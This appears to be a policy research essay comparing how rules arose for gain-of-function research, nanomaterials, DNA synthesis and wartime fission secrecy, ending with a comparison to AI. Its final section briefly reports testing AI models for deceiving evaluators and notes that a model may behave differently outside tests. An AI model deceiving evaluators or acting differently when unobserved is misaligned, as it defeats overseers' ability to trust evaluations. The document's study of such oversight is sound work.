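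Critics of gain-of-function research were just as unhappy, because the list contained almost no virology. One of them, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, told Britschgi that NIH staff responsible for viruses had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting the projects in their own portfolios. Britschgi does not report the staff's side of this accusation. But whether the cause was obstruction or confusion, a definition that stops tuberculosis grants and misses most virus research is hard to apply.

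OSTP was supposed to publish the new policy by 2 September 2025. It did so on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late, and the suspensions continued in the meantime.

### A pandemic of disputed origin

COVID-19 has done more to change these rules than any confirmed laboratory accident, although nobody has established how it began. The virus may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or it may have escaped from a laboratory there. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, also with low confidence. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group needed.

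The administration was more certain. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), listed COVID-19 and the 1977 flu among events that laboratory accidents or similar incidents had "likely caused". Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* called the theory unsupported. That is too strong, since several intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory origin, but the public evidence does not justify "likely" either.

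Officials had a case for stricter rules even without knowing whether research caused the pandemic. Countries have reported more than seven million deaths from COVID-19, so even if the chance that research was responsible is only one in five, the expected toll from research is about 1.4 million deaths. That would justify a good deal of caution, even to someone who thinks an animal origin is more likely. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, made a version of this argument at the signing of the order, when he said that such research always carries some danger of an accidental leak that starts a pandemic.

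The calculation is a weaker argument for these particular rules. If the virus did come from a laboratory, it could have been a natural virus collected from bats, and a ban on enhancing pathogens would not have prevented its escape. A ban on American funding also would not stop a Chinese laboratory from using Chinese money. The 2014 accidents all happened in American government laboratories, so the disputed origin explains the emphasis on foreign research better than a general concern for safety does.

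Two administrations with different views of the pandemic's origin both tightened the rules because of it. Uncertainty about the origin may have prolonged the pressure for tighter rules. Investigators explained the 2014 accidents within months, and most people then lost interest, but senators were still arguing about Wuhan at a hearing the day after the 2026 policy came out. AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reported that Anthony Fauci, who had led the NIH institute that funded some of the work in Wuhan, declined to answer dozens of questions.

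### What the 2026 policy forbids

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) restricts two categories of work. The first is dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may not fund anywhere. A project falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes, and if the result could seriously harm society. The policy adds plants and animals to the hosts it protects, and counts the creation of mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones) as a dangerous outcome.

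The second category is international research of concern. Agencies may not fund life-science research in a country of concern, or research abroad by listed institutions or individuals. Before funding potentially threatening work in other countries with weak oversight, they must assess the risk and the foreign institution's ability to manage it.

Between the forbidden and the ordinary lies "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which an agency may fund after a review. A virologist with such a proposal would go through these steps:

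1. The virologist states in writing whether the project meets either definition, and an official at the institution certifies the application.
2. A committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the virologist prepare a first analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, the committee and the virologist write a full assessment and a plan for preventing dangerous results.
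4. A single federal review body examines these documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
5. The agency decides. If it pays for the work, the local committee checks the plan at least once a year.

If the work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the virologist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The federal body is officially called the independent third-party review body. It is independent of any one funder, but the funding agencies set it up together, officials may sit on it, and it only advises. This improves on the 2017 framework, under which one department both funded and reviewed the research, but it falls short of what many critics wanted. Britschgi explains that a body fully outside the funding departments would need an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service lists a Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, that would create such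 a body.

Bhattacharya, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It is the first prohibition under that name, but the NIH Guidelines of 1976 already ruled out some experiments that would make microbes resistant to drugs, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy.

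### Audits and penalties

Under the 1976 system, NIH mostly learned of violations from the people who had committed them. The U.S. Government policy addresses this problem more directly than its predecessors by allowing the review body to audit, at random, up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say that their projects are not dangerous. The body could choose to audit far fewer, but if it audited the full quarter, a researcher who made one false statement would have a 25 per cent chance of facing an audit, and one who made five would have about a 76 per cent chance of facing at least one.

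An institution that breaks the rules may lose its federal funding immediately and become ineligible for life-science money for up to five years. Every award must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word refers to the False Claims Act, under which a recipient that knowingly lies to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who knows of the lie can bring the case and share in the proceeds, so laboratory staff may do more than auditors to enforce the policy.

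NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept existing suspensions of flagged projects in place until agencies had issued their guidance and set up the review body. Those projects could enter the new process only after both steps were complete.

### Private money and computer models

The 2025 order gave OSTP 180 days to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, along with a proposal for any new laws it needed. The 2026 policy hands the question to an interagency working group and concedes that stopping all such research would require legislation. Until then, the rules vary with the institution:

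- A university that takes federal life-science money must check all its life-science research and report privately funded projects in either gain-of-function category every year. The policy urges it to stop dangerous ones but does not forbid them.
- A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. If it does not, it may find it harder to win federal grants and contracts later.

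NIH had nearly the same gap in 1976. Joseph Califano used drug approvals to narrow it, but the 2026 policy has no similar measure. A company that doesn't want federal money can still legally do most of what the policy forbids others to do, unless the work involves a listed select agent or breaks some other law.

The policy also leaves a gap for computational work. Researchers may use federal money to build software, including AI models, and to design new biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the organism. If one group designed a dangerous virus entirely on a computer and published the design, the policy would not prohibit its work. A second group that asked for federal money to make the virus would face the ban, but a privately funded group at a company outside the federal system might not.

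Drawing the line at the physical organism is reasonable because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and a ban on risky designs would be hard to enforce and could stop a great deal of vaccine research. But the line is only as good as the controls on turning designs into organisms. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that, the month before, technology executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed an open letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records. For AI itself, the policy commits OSTP only to convening a group to monitor developments.

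### The scientific societies' objections

ASM (2026) supported oversight in principle but objected that the definitions were broad, the penalties high and the difference between the two gain-of-function categories "ambiguous as written". It warned that the resulting bans would leave the country less prepared for infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The society has an interest in its members' grants, but it does not oppose regulation as such, and in the 1990s it helped save the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

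Its complaint about ambiguity is well founded. The government will not fund a project with a "substantial" risk of a dangerous outcome, but may fund one that could "potentially" have such an outcome. The policy explains "potentially" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the eyes of experts, but never defines "substantial". If specialists put the chance at 5 per cent, nobody can tell from the text whether the project needs a review or is forbidden. A researcher who guesses wrong could lose five years of funding, because the penalties also cover failing to recognize that work had become dangerous.

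Other passages of the policy contradict each other. One requires a review committee only at institutions that do potentially dangerous work, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-science funding. The policy allows potential gain-of-function research after review, but its definition of the required safety plan says the plan is not a way to allow such research. One section gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, nevertheless calls the policy "a single, clear standard".

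Some of this could disappear when agencies write their guidance, so the first reactions may prove too harsh or too kind. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for years, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible results "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Not every scientific body complained. Galen Cobb (2026) summarized the requirements for the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* without objecting to them.

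### A gene-therapy death and a bathroom spray

All the pauses in pathogen research came after someone made or mishandled a dangerous virus, or after a pandemic that might have started in a laboratory. Two incidents from other fields help separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the surrounding institutions.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999, as a volunteer in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, he received a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. His was the first death publicly attributed to gene therapy.

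Investigators found that the researchers had treated Jesse Gelsinger although his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit, and had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. The university and the trial's leader also had financial interests in a company that stood to gain from the work. When NIH asked researchers across the country about trials that used the same kind of virus, they reported 691 serious adverse events. The NIH Guidelines required prompt reporting, but the researchers had promptly reported only 39 of these events.

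A young man's death exposed years of neglected rules, and the government responded by strengthening bodies that already existed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted the university's gene-therapy trials. The FDA and NIH tightened monitoring, and NIH required researchers to complete the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's review before enrolling anyone. The health department moved its office for protecting research subjects out of NIH and gave it more authority. Not all of these changes lasted, and NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials twenty years after the man died.

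The other incident involved a product named after nanotechnology. In late March 2006 a German company began selling Magic Nano, a spray that put a protective coating on glass and bathroom tiles. Within days about a hundred people had reported breathing trouble, and several went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The company recalled the spray, and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment warned the public. The ETC Group, an activist organization, renewed its call for a moratorium on nanotechnology products.

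In May the institute announced that the spray contained no nanoparticles. The name referred to the thinness of the film it left. The injuries were real and probably came from breathing very fine droplets of the coating, but they were not evidence about nanomaterials. Interest faded quickly. The authorities had treated the spray like any other harmful household product, and no new institution for nanotechnology followed.

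The Foresight Institute published the last version of its guidelines on 6 April 2006, about a week after the first warnings about the Magic Nano spray. The scare gave the institute no useful example, because a spray that irritates the lungs has nothing to do with a self-replicating machine. Even if the spray had been full of toxic nanoparticles, the natural response would have been stricter testing of chemicals and consumer products.

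### Do incidents build institutions?

These cases count heavily against the idea that an institution needs an incident first, since recombinant DNA got its rules without one. They also show that an incident is not enough, since Magic Nano hurt about a hundred people and led to no lasting institution. In most of the other cases, officials used an incident to tighten an existing system or apply it to a new target.

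Incidents sometimes do more. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man, obtained plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because possessing plague was not itself a crime. The next year Congress passed a law that led to the first rules on transfers of select agents, and it strengthened those rules after the anthrax letters of 2001. In Britain, a laboratory worker caught smallpox in 1973, and two people died after catching it in turn. An inquiry followed, and then a new national advisory group on dangerous pathogens. In both countries people were already handling the pathogens, and the government could quickly name an agency or committee to take charge.

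The gain-of-function pauses are better evidence of how quickly, and in what direction, incidents change policy than of whether incidents lead to new institutions. By 2011 American biologists already worked under grant conditions, local biosafety committees and a national advisory board, so a new scare could do little except change what these covered. After the accidents of 2014, the White House acted within four months, but it chose a remedy that critics had prepared for a different danger. After COVID-19, the direction of policy depended partly on which explanation of the pandemic the president believed.

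Rules made in response to incidents may also be less stable. OSTP and the health department have replaced the main gain-of-function policy repeatedly since 2012, and the 2024 version was dropped before it was due to take effect. The NIH Guidelines have changed far more often, but through a regular procedure that left the committees in place. A likely reason for the difference is that each new gain-of-function policy responded to a particular alarm, and the next administration had its own view of what had gone wrong. The lack of legislation cannot explain it, because neither set of rules has its own statute. NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 came out three weeks after the gain-of-function ban, but according to NIH (2026), the agency had spent months gathering comments through six regional listening sessions and an online portal.

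For molecular nanotechnology, the incident explanation depends almost entirely on field maturity, because a machine that nobody has built cannot cause an accident. Joy's article and Crichton's novel frightened people without an accident, but people directed that fear at nanotubes and sprays. The Foresight drafters could not wait for an incident, because the accident they feared most would leave nobody alive to regulate the technology.

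## Three further cases that test the explanations

Comparing recombinant DNA with molecular nanotechnology is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Biologists had a working technique, warnings from leaders of their own field and a funder that could punish disobedience, while advocates of molecular nanotechnology had none of these. Any one, any two or all three of these differences could account for the outcomes, so seven explanations fit equally well. Industry structure and visible incidents are weaker explanations on this evidence alone, since both fields were small and neither had suffered an accident.

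Better evidence comes from three fields that had some of these advantages but lacked others. Nanomaterials shared a name and a period with molecular nanotechnology, but companies were already selling them and toxicologists could test them. The companies that make DNA to order were few and had commercial customers. The nuclear physicists who tried to keep their results secret in 1939 and 1940 had no product to sell and were not under threat of regulation.

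### Loke's six efforts

Jia Yuan Loke compared several such cases during a summer fellowship, to find out whether AI companies might reduce risks through self-governance. For the study, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke gathered 20 candidates from internet searches, the academic literature and colleagues' suggestions. Loke spent an hour or two on each and rated it high (5), moderate (3) or low (1) on three criteria:

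- private actors led the effort, with little involvement from governments or standards bodies;
- it concerned a technology;
- it addressed harm to third parties.

The first two criteria counted double. An effort rated high (5) on both and moderate (3) on the third would score (2 × 5 + 2 × 5 + 3) ÷ 5, or 4.6.

Seven cases seemed similar enough to AI development, and Loke dropped one for lack of information. That left Asilomar, the physicists' secrecy, and efforts by biology journals, synthetic biologists, DNA manufacturers and people in nanotechnology. Loke judged the first two the most successful, and found five factors that seemed to make self-governance more likely:

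- the risks are salient;
- the government looks likely to step in if private actors do nothing;
- the field or industry is small;
- gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, support the effort;
- scientists with strong credentials support it.

Loke thought no single factor was decisive, but the most successful efforts had all or nearly all of them. In nanotechnology, the risks were less salient and the effort failed. This fits the field-maturity explanation, but it also fits the scientific-standing explanation, because a danger seems less real when prominent chemists call it impossible.

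Loke acknowledged that the ratings were subjective, that the cases were few and mostly from biotechnology, and that it was hard to isolate the effect of any one factor. Loke added that, by looking for distinct efforts, the study had probably missed industries where self-governance grew gradually.

The six cases also can't show why efforts begin in some fields and never in others, because all six are efforts that people made. They are better evidence about why some efforts succeed, but with only six cases, a factor could easily match the outcomes by chance. If a factor with no real effect happened to be present in exactly two of the six, the chance that those two would be the most successful ones is one in 15. With five such factors, all independent, the chance that at least one would match is about 29 per cent. Loke's factors are therefore best treated as hypotheses to check against the details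 of each case.

### Nanomaterials and the existing regulators

In 2003, when the fear of runaway machines was at its height, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for regulation to control people's exposure to them. The academies wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new substances, even if the same chemical was already sold in larger pieces. They discussed grey goo in an annex and advised regulators to concentrate on more immediate problems.

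Nanoparticles were easier to regulate because scientists could measure their effects. In 2008 a team led by Ken Donaldson, a toxicologist at the University of Edinburgh, injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like that from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones had little effect. Regulators could use such results to decide which nanotubes needed the most care.

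Some companies acted before regulators did. In June 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the advocacy group Environmental Defense published a six-step framework: describe the material and its use, profile its life cycle, evaluate the risks, choose ways to manage them, record a decision and act on it, and review the decision as evidence comes in. DuPont tried the framework on three materials and promised to apply it to its own nanomaterials. The framework went well beyond the Foresight scorecards because DuPont had real materials to assess. But no other company had to use it, and a coalition of unions and environmental groups had already rejected the draft, fearing that a voluntary scheme would delay regulation.

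The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also began with a voluntary programme, asking companies in January 2008 to report what they knew about the nanomaterials they made, imported or used. According to *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*, the agency approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, but a year later only 29 companies had responded, with data on 123 materials. A research firm estimated that as many as 1,000 companies might be making or using such materials, in which case about 3 per cent took part. The EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials that were probably on the market.

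The agency then moved slowly to make reporting mandatory, proposing a rule in 2015 and issuing it on 12 January 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) describes it as the first federal environmental regulation to impose reporting requirements specifically for nanoscale materials. Companies had to report once on each material, including how much they made, how they used it and what they knew about exposure and toxicity. The rule did not require new safety tests. It remains in place, although the agency has announced in its *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* that it needs to change the size standards that exempt small firms.

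The European Union went further by changing what companies must submit to register a chemical. *Metadata Stewardship in Nanosafety Research* explains that the EU's general chemicals regulation, like the American law, predated the widespread use of nanomaterials and did not distinguish them from larger pieces of the same substance. In December 2018 the European Commission amended the regulation to cover "nanoforms", versions of a substance that differ in features such as particle size, shape or surface treatment. Since January 2020 companies have had to describe the nanoforms they register and justify assessing any of them as a group. A company may not sell a substance that requires registration without registering it.

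These European rules pass the five tests for a risk-governance institution. A permanent agency administers them, they bind companies, they are enforced through access to the market, officials have a procedure for amending them, and they do not depend on any founder. But nobody built a new organization, because existing regulators already handled toxic substances. *Expert consensus on an in vitro approach to assess pulmonary fibrogenic potential* reported that governments generally agreed that existing frameworks suited nanomaterials, with some adaptation. The US Food and Drug Administration took the same view of its own framework, according to *Nanosystems in Cosmetic Products*, and did not adopt a regulatory definition of a nanomaterial.

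Biologists in 1974 had no such regulator. No agency was clearly responsible for a harmless gut bacterium with a new gene in it, so NIH had to set up a committee. Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had written its own ordinance for recombinant DNA, considered whether to do the same for nanomaterials in 2008. Its public health department advised the city council against a new ordinance and recommended surveying local users and offering advice on safe handling.

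The International Organization for Standardization published a technical report on workplace safety for nanomaterials in 2008 and a definition of "nanotechnology" two years later. Its standards are binding only if a law or contract adopts them. Whether all this governs nanomaterials well is a separate question. *Too Enabling to Fail* (Surber 2025) starts from earlier researchers' view that risk regulation had failed for emerging technologies and that something new was needed.

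The gap is clearest for devices that perform a task. *Environmental and health risks of nanorobots* (Arvidsson and Hansen, 2020) reviews machines such as magnetically steered metal rods that carry drugs and DNA cages that open when they meet a particular molecule. Researchers have made nano-sized robots of some kind since 2005. None copies itself, but one could harm a patient if it lost its steering or contained toxic metal. Arvidsson and Hansen found little research on these risks and could not tell which parts of the medical-device rules would apply. Evidently, having a technique that worked in the laboratory was not enough to prompt rules written specifically for it.

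Nanomaterials therefore only partly support the maturity explanation. They had products and measurable hazards, and they got binding rules, which molecular nanotechnology never did. But the American reporting rule came thirteen years after the academies' study, while the biologists had federal rules two years after their call for a halt. The EPA had the legal power to demand reports all along but at first chose not to. NIH was already funding most of the biologists and could attach conditions to its grants, whereas the nanomaterials industry had no single funder.

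### Companies that sell DNA

Laboratories can order genes from companies that assemble the DNA chemically and post it. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook, in New York, showed the danger by building a working poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially supplied pieces of DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace what followed. One early seller, Blue Heron, tested software that compared each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and a person checked any match. Other companies screened only sometimes or not at all. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short, deliberately harmless fragment of smallpox DNA and received it at a house in London.

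That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to influence the law. In 2004 Congress had made unauthorized synthesis of smallpox virus a serious crime. The definition was so broad that it arguably covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, and sellers feared that they might break the law by filling an innocent order. This is an example of the shadow of hierarchy, except that the companies were responding to a badly drafted law that already existed and wanted a better one.

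The industry was concentrated, with four companies holding about 80 per cent of the market by Loke's account, but agreement still took three years. A group founded by five German companies drafted a code under which a human expert would examine suspicious orders. Experts were expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In July 2009 two of the largest sellers proposed a fully automatic check against a fixed list, which would have been faster but less thorough. They withdrew the proposal by September, after critics called it weaker than what many companies were already doing. In November they joined three others in the new International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required human review.

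Customers helped maintain the standard. Loke reports that large drug companies, which bought a lot of DNA and had reputations to protect, pressed sellers to screen orders and customers. A small seller would have found its largest buyer harder to ignore than the consortium.

The government published voluntary guidance in October 2010, and some in the industry thought it weaker than their own rules. A 2015 study found that compliance was nonetheless widespread. But a buyer with bad intentions needs only one seller that does not screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that smaller sellers were still screening inconsistently in 2024.

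An obvious remedy had been available for years. In December 2006 the government's biosecurity board recommended tying federal research money to the use of compliant sellers. The White House wrote such a condition in April 2024, and a new president ordered its replacement in May 2025. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how it works:

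- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more units of sequence, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
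- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

The requirements take full effect in October 2027. The arrangement passes four of the five tests on paper, since it has a responsible body, rules that bind grantees, a funding lever and a review at least every four years. Its predecessor did not survive a change of government, and it is too early to know whether this one will. Enforcement also depends on NIST, whose duties under the policy are subject to available funding.

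Experts welcomed the policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that draws on *Science*, says the bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that someone could evade the check by splitting an order into fragments too short to screen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that there are other ways to alter DNA.

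The largest gap is again purchases made with private money. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded, and Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of worldwide purchases at 30 to 40 per cent. If federally funded and private customers bought the same amount on average, the policy would directly cover about 23 to 30 per cent of the world market. The true figure may be lower, because drug companies are large buyers. Sellers that serve both groups may decide to screen everyone, but a seller with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

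Major sellers have therefore asked for a law covering the whole American market. Two bills are before Congress, and the European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. The major sellers already pay for screening, and a law would make cheaper rivals pay for it too. Like Biogen in Cambridge, they would also find known rules useful.

Gene synthesis had a working technique, respected scientists who took the danger seriously, a small number of sellers, and customers who wanted safeguards. These conditions were enough to produce a voluntary code that most of the industry followed, but binding rules came only when the government used its funding to impose them, eighteen years after its own advisers had suggested doing so.

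### The physicists' silence, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When chemists in Berlin reported around the end of 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split, he saw that a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each split released. Two or more might split further nuclei, and the reaction could multiply, much as Drexler later imagined replicators multiplying. The number of neutrons was therefore the key fact to keep from Germany.

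In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel laureate whose Paris laboratory was working on the same question, and asked him to consider withholding his results. The following month Szilard and Enrico Fermi, in separate teams at Columbia University, both detected the neutrons. They sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to delay them. But Joliot-Curie's group published its first result in March, declined to join the agreement to delay publication, and published an estimate of the number of neutrons in April. The Columbia teams saw no point in waiting and released their own papers. Within days of the second French paper, two scientists in Hamburg told the German War Office that nuclear physics might make a far more powerful explosive possible.

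Only a handful of laboratories could do these experiments, and their leaders knew one another, but a single refusal still defeated the plan.

The second attempt went better. By the spring of 1940 Europe was at war, and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. He disliked secrecy but agreed not to publish. In June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a paper on element 93, one step from plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organized a committee under the National Academy of Sciences. Journal editors sent it sensitive papers, and it asked authors to hold back those that might help an enemy.

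Withholding Fermi's measurement may have affected the German project. In 1941 German physicists measured the absorption of impure graphite, got too high a figure, and came to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. They might have recognized their mistake if they had seen Fermi's figure, though historians disagree about how far the mistake set the project back. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

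Breit's committee was not yet a risk-governance institution, because editors cooperated by choice, no rule bound authors, and wartime classification soon took over its work. The government later made the restriction permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it.

This case weakens two explanations. No legislature was threatening to regulate physics, so scientists can restrain themselves without fear of a regulator. The physicists also acted on a projected danger, as the Foresight drafters did, since nobody could yet build a bomb and no reactor ran until Fermi's team started one in December 1942. But unlike the drafters, the physicists were already doing work that mattered to the danger, and they could decline to publish a particular number from it.

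The contrast between 1939 and 1940 is also useful because so much stayed the same. The field was still small, its leaders were still eminent, and the technique had advanced only a little. But war had made the danger from Germany much harder to dismiss, and journals now had a common procedure for holding back papers. These two changes came within about a year of each other, so the history does not show which mattered more.

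### Which explanations survive

| | Recombinant DNA | Molecular nanotechnology | Nanomaterials | Gene synthesis | Fission secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field maturity | Working technique | No assembler | Products on sale | Products on sale | Working experiments, no reactor or bomb |
| Scientific standing | High | Low | High | High | High |
| Outside pressure | NIH grants, then bills in Congress | None that could bind | Chemicals law, used late | Large customers; federal funding from 2024 | No regulator; war and journals |
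| Industry structure | Few laboratories, one main funder | Few people, almost no companies | Perhaps 1,000 companies | Four main sellers | A few laboratories |
| Visible incident | None | None | One false alarm, Magic Nano | Alarming demonstrations, no known harm | None |
| Result | New committees and binding rules | Voluntary text | Binding rules from existing regulators | Voluntary code, then a funding condition | Voluntary secrecy, then law |

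Field maturity still holds up as a necessary condition, but it requires less than a working technology. There has to be something people are already doing, or could do now, that a rule can usefully restrict. Four of the five fields met this condition and ended with binding rules of some kind, while molecular nanotechnology did neither. Five cases cannot prove that the condition is necessary, but none of them is a counterexample.

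Outside pressure is also necessary, though partly by definition, because an arrangement counts as an institution only if someone outside it has leverage. What happened without such pressure is more informative. Most companies ignored the EPA's voluntary programme, some small DNA sellers never screened reliably, and the physicists' first pact collapsed after a single refusal. Two of the fields did have good voluntary codes, and many DNA companies followed theirs for years, but the codes did not bind people who stayed out.

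A small field helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Nanomaterials came under binding rules even though the field had hundreds of companies. Only a dozen people drafted the Foresight Guidelines, but they had no power to bind anyone. Small numbers probably matter more for speed and for voluntary agreement, as in the 1974 moratorium. Visible incidents also help but aren't necessary, since the biologists and the physicists both acted without one.

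These cases cannot separate the effect of scientific standing from that of field maturity. Respected scientists took the danger seriously in all four fields where there was something to regulate, but most did not in the one field where there was nothing. A cleaner test would need a case in which eminent scientists warned about something that nobody could yet make.

Mirror life partly tests whether eminent scientists can win rules against a hypothetical technology. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away and asked researchers not to create them. Less than two years later, the American government listed mirror organisms among the outcomes it would not fund. Eminent scientists thus seem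 able to win a rule against a hypothetical organism, at least when it can be added to an existing funding policy. Drexler had neither their standing nor such a policy to build on, so it remains unclear whether eminent chemists could have founded an institution for assemblers from nothing.

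## AI compared on maturity, scientific standing and incidents

In 2015 artificial intelligence looked more like molecular nanotechnology than like recombinant DNA. Grace studied the Asilomar meeting partly to learn whether efforts to prepare for dangerous AI were unrealistically ambitious. She compared Asilomar with those efforts on six features that make such work look unpromising, and the differences she found included timing and expert support. People working on AI risk were mostly preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away, whereas the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do. Leading biologists also ran their own safety effort, while AI researchers seldom led the work on AI risk.

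She also considered both dangers speculative, hard to evaluate and possibly too severe for people to learn from their mistakes. She thought AI risk was more novel because it included possibilities with no obvious policy response, such as total unemployment or government by machines. Eleven years later, her comparison of timing and expert support is out of date.

### Systems in use and systems feared

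The AI systems in use today are language models and "agents", programs that use such models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. People inside AI companies worry most about systems that do not exist yet, which would do the research needed to build their own successors, perhaps faster than people could check it.

Today's systems already do part of that research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic revealed an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June the company said that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its code. Somebody still had to choose the experiments and interpret the results, so this figure does not measure AI's share of the research.

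Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. He told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, by 2028, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). That is close to the earliest dates people had in mind in 2015, since fifteen years from Grace's study is 2030, and the main change is that most of those fifteen years have passed.

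The AI systems now in use clearly resemble recombinant DNA. Companies train models and run tests every day, and a rule could permit these activities, forbid them or require a review. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told the same hearing that the AI company OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents during one cybersecurity test. A committee could have examined the plan for that test beforehand, much as biosafety committees examined proposals to copy rat genes in 1976, whereas the Foresight drafters never had a plan to examine.

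In maturity, the feared AI systems fall between recombinant DNA and molecular nanotechnology. A biologist in 1973 could have made a worrying organism within weeks, but nobody can yet build an AI that improves itself without human help. AI companies are, however, moving toward the feared systems by improving products they already sell, whereas an assembler required a long series of inventions that hardly anyone was funding. AI also meets the looser condition that James Lewis drew from Asilomar, since many of its builders think the dangerous version is very likely to arrive soon.

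AI developers also get better feedback than they did in 2015. Grace explained that people can prepare for a disaster they have never seen if they can repeatedly measure something closely tied to it. For example, someone who fears that global warming will stop an ocean current can track carbon dioxide, even if the current never slows. She found no strong example of such a measure for recombinant DNA or AI. Developers can now test whether a model deceives its evaluators and whether a change in training makes it do so less often, although a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

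### Who warns and who dissents

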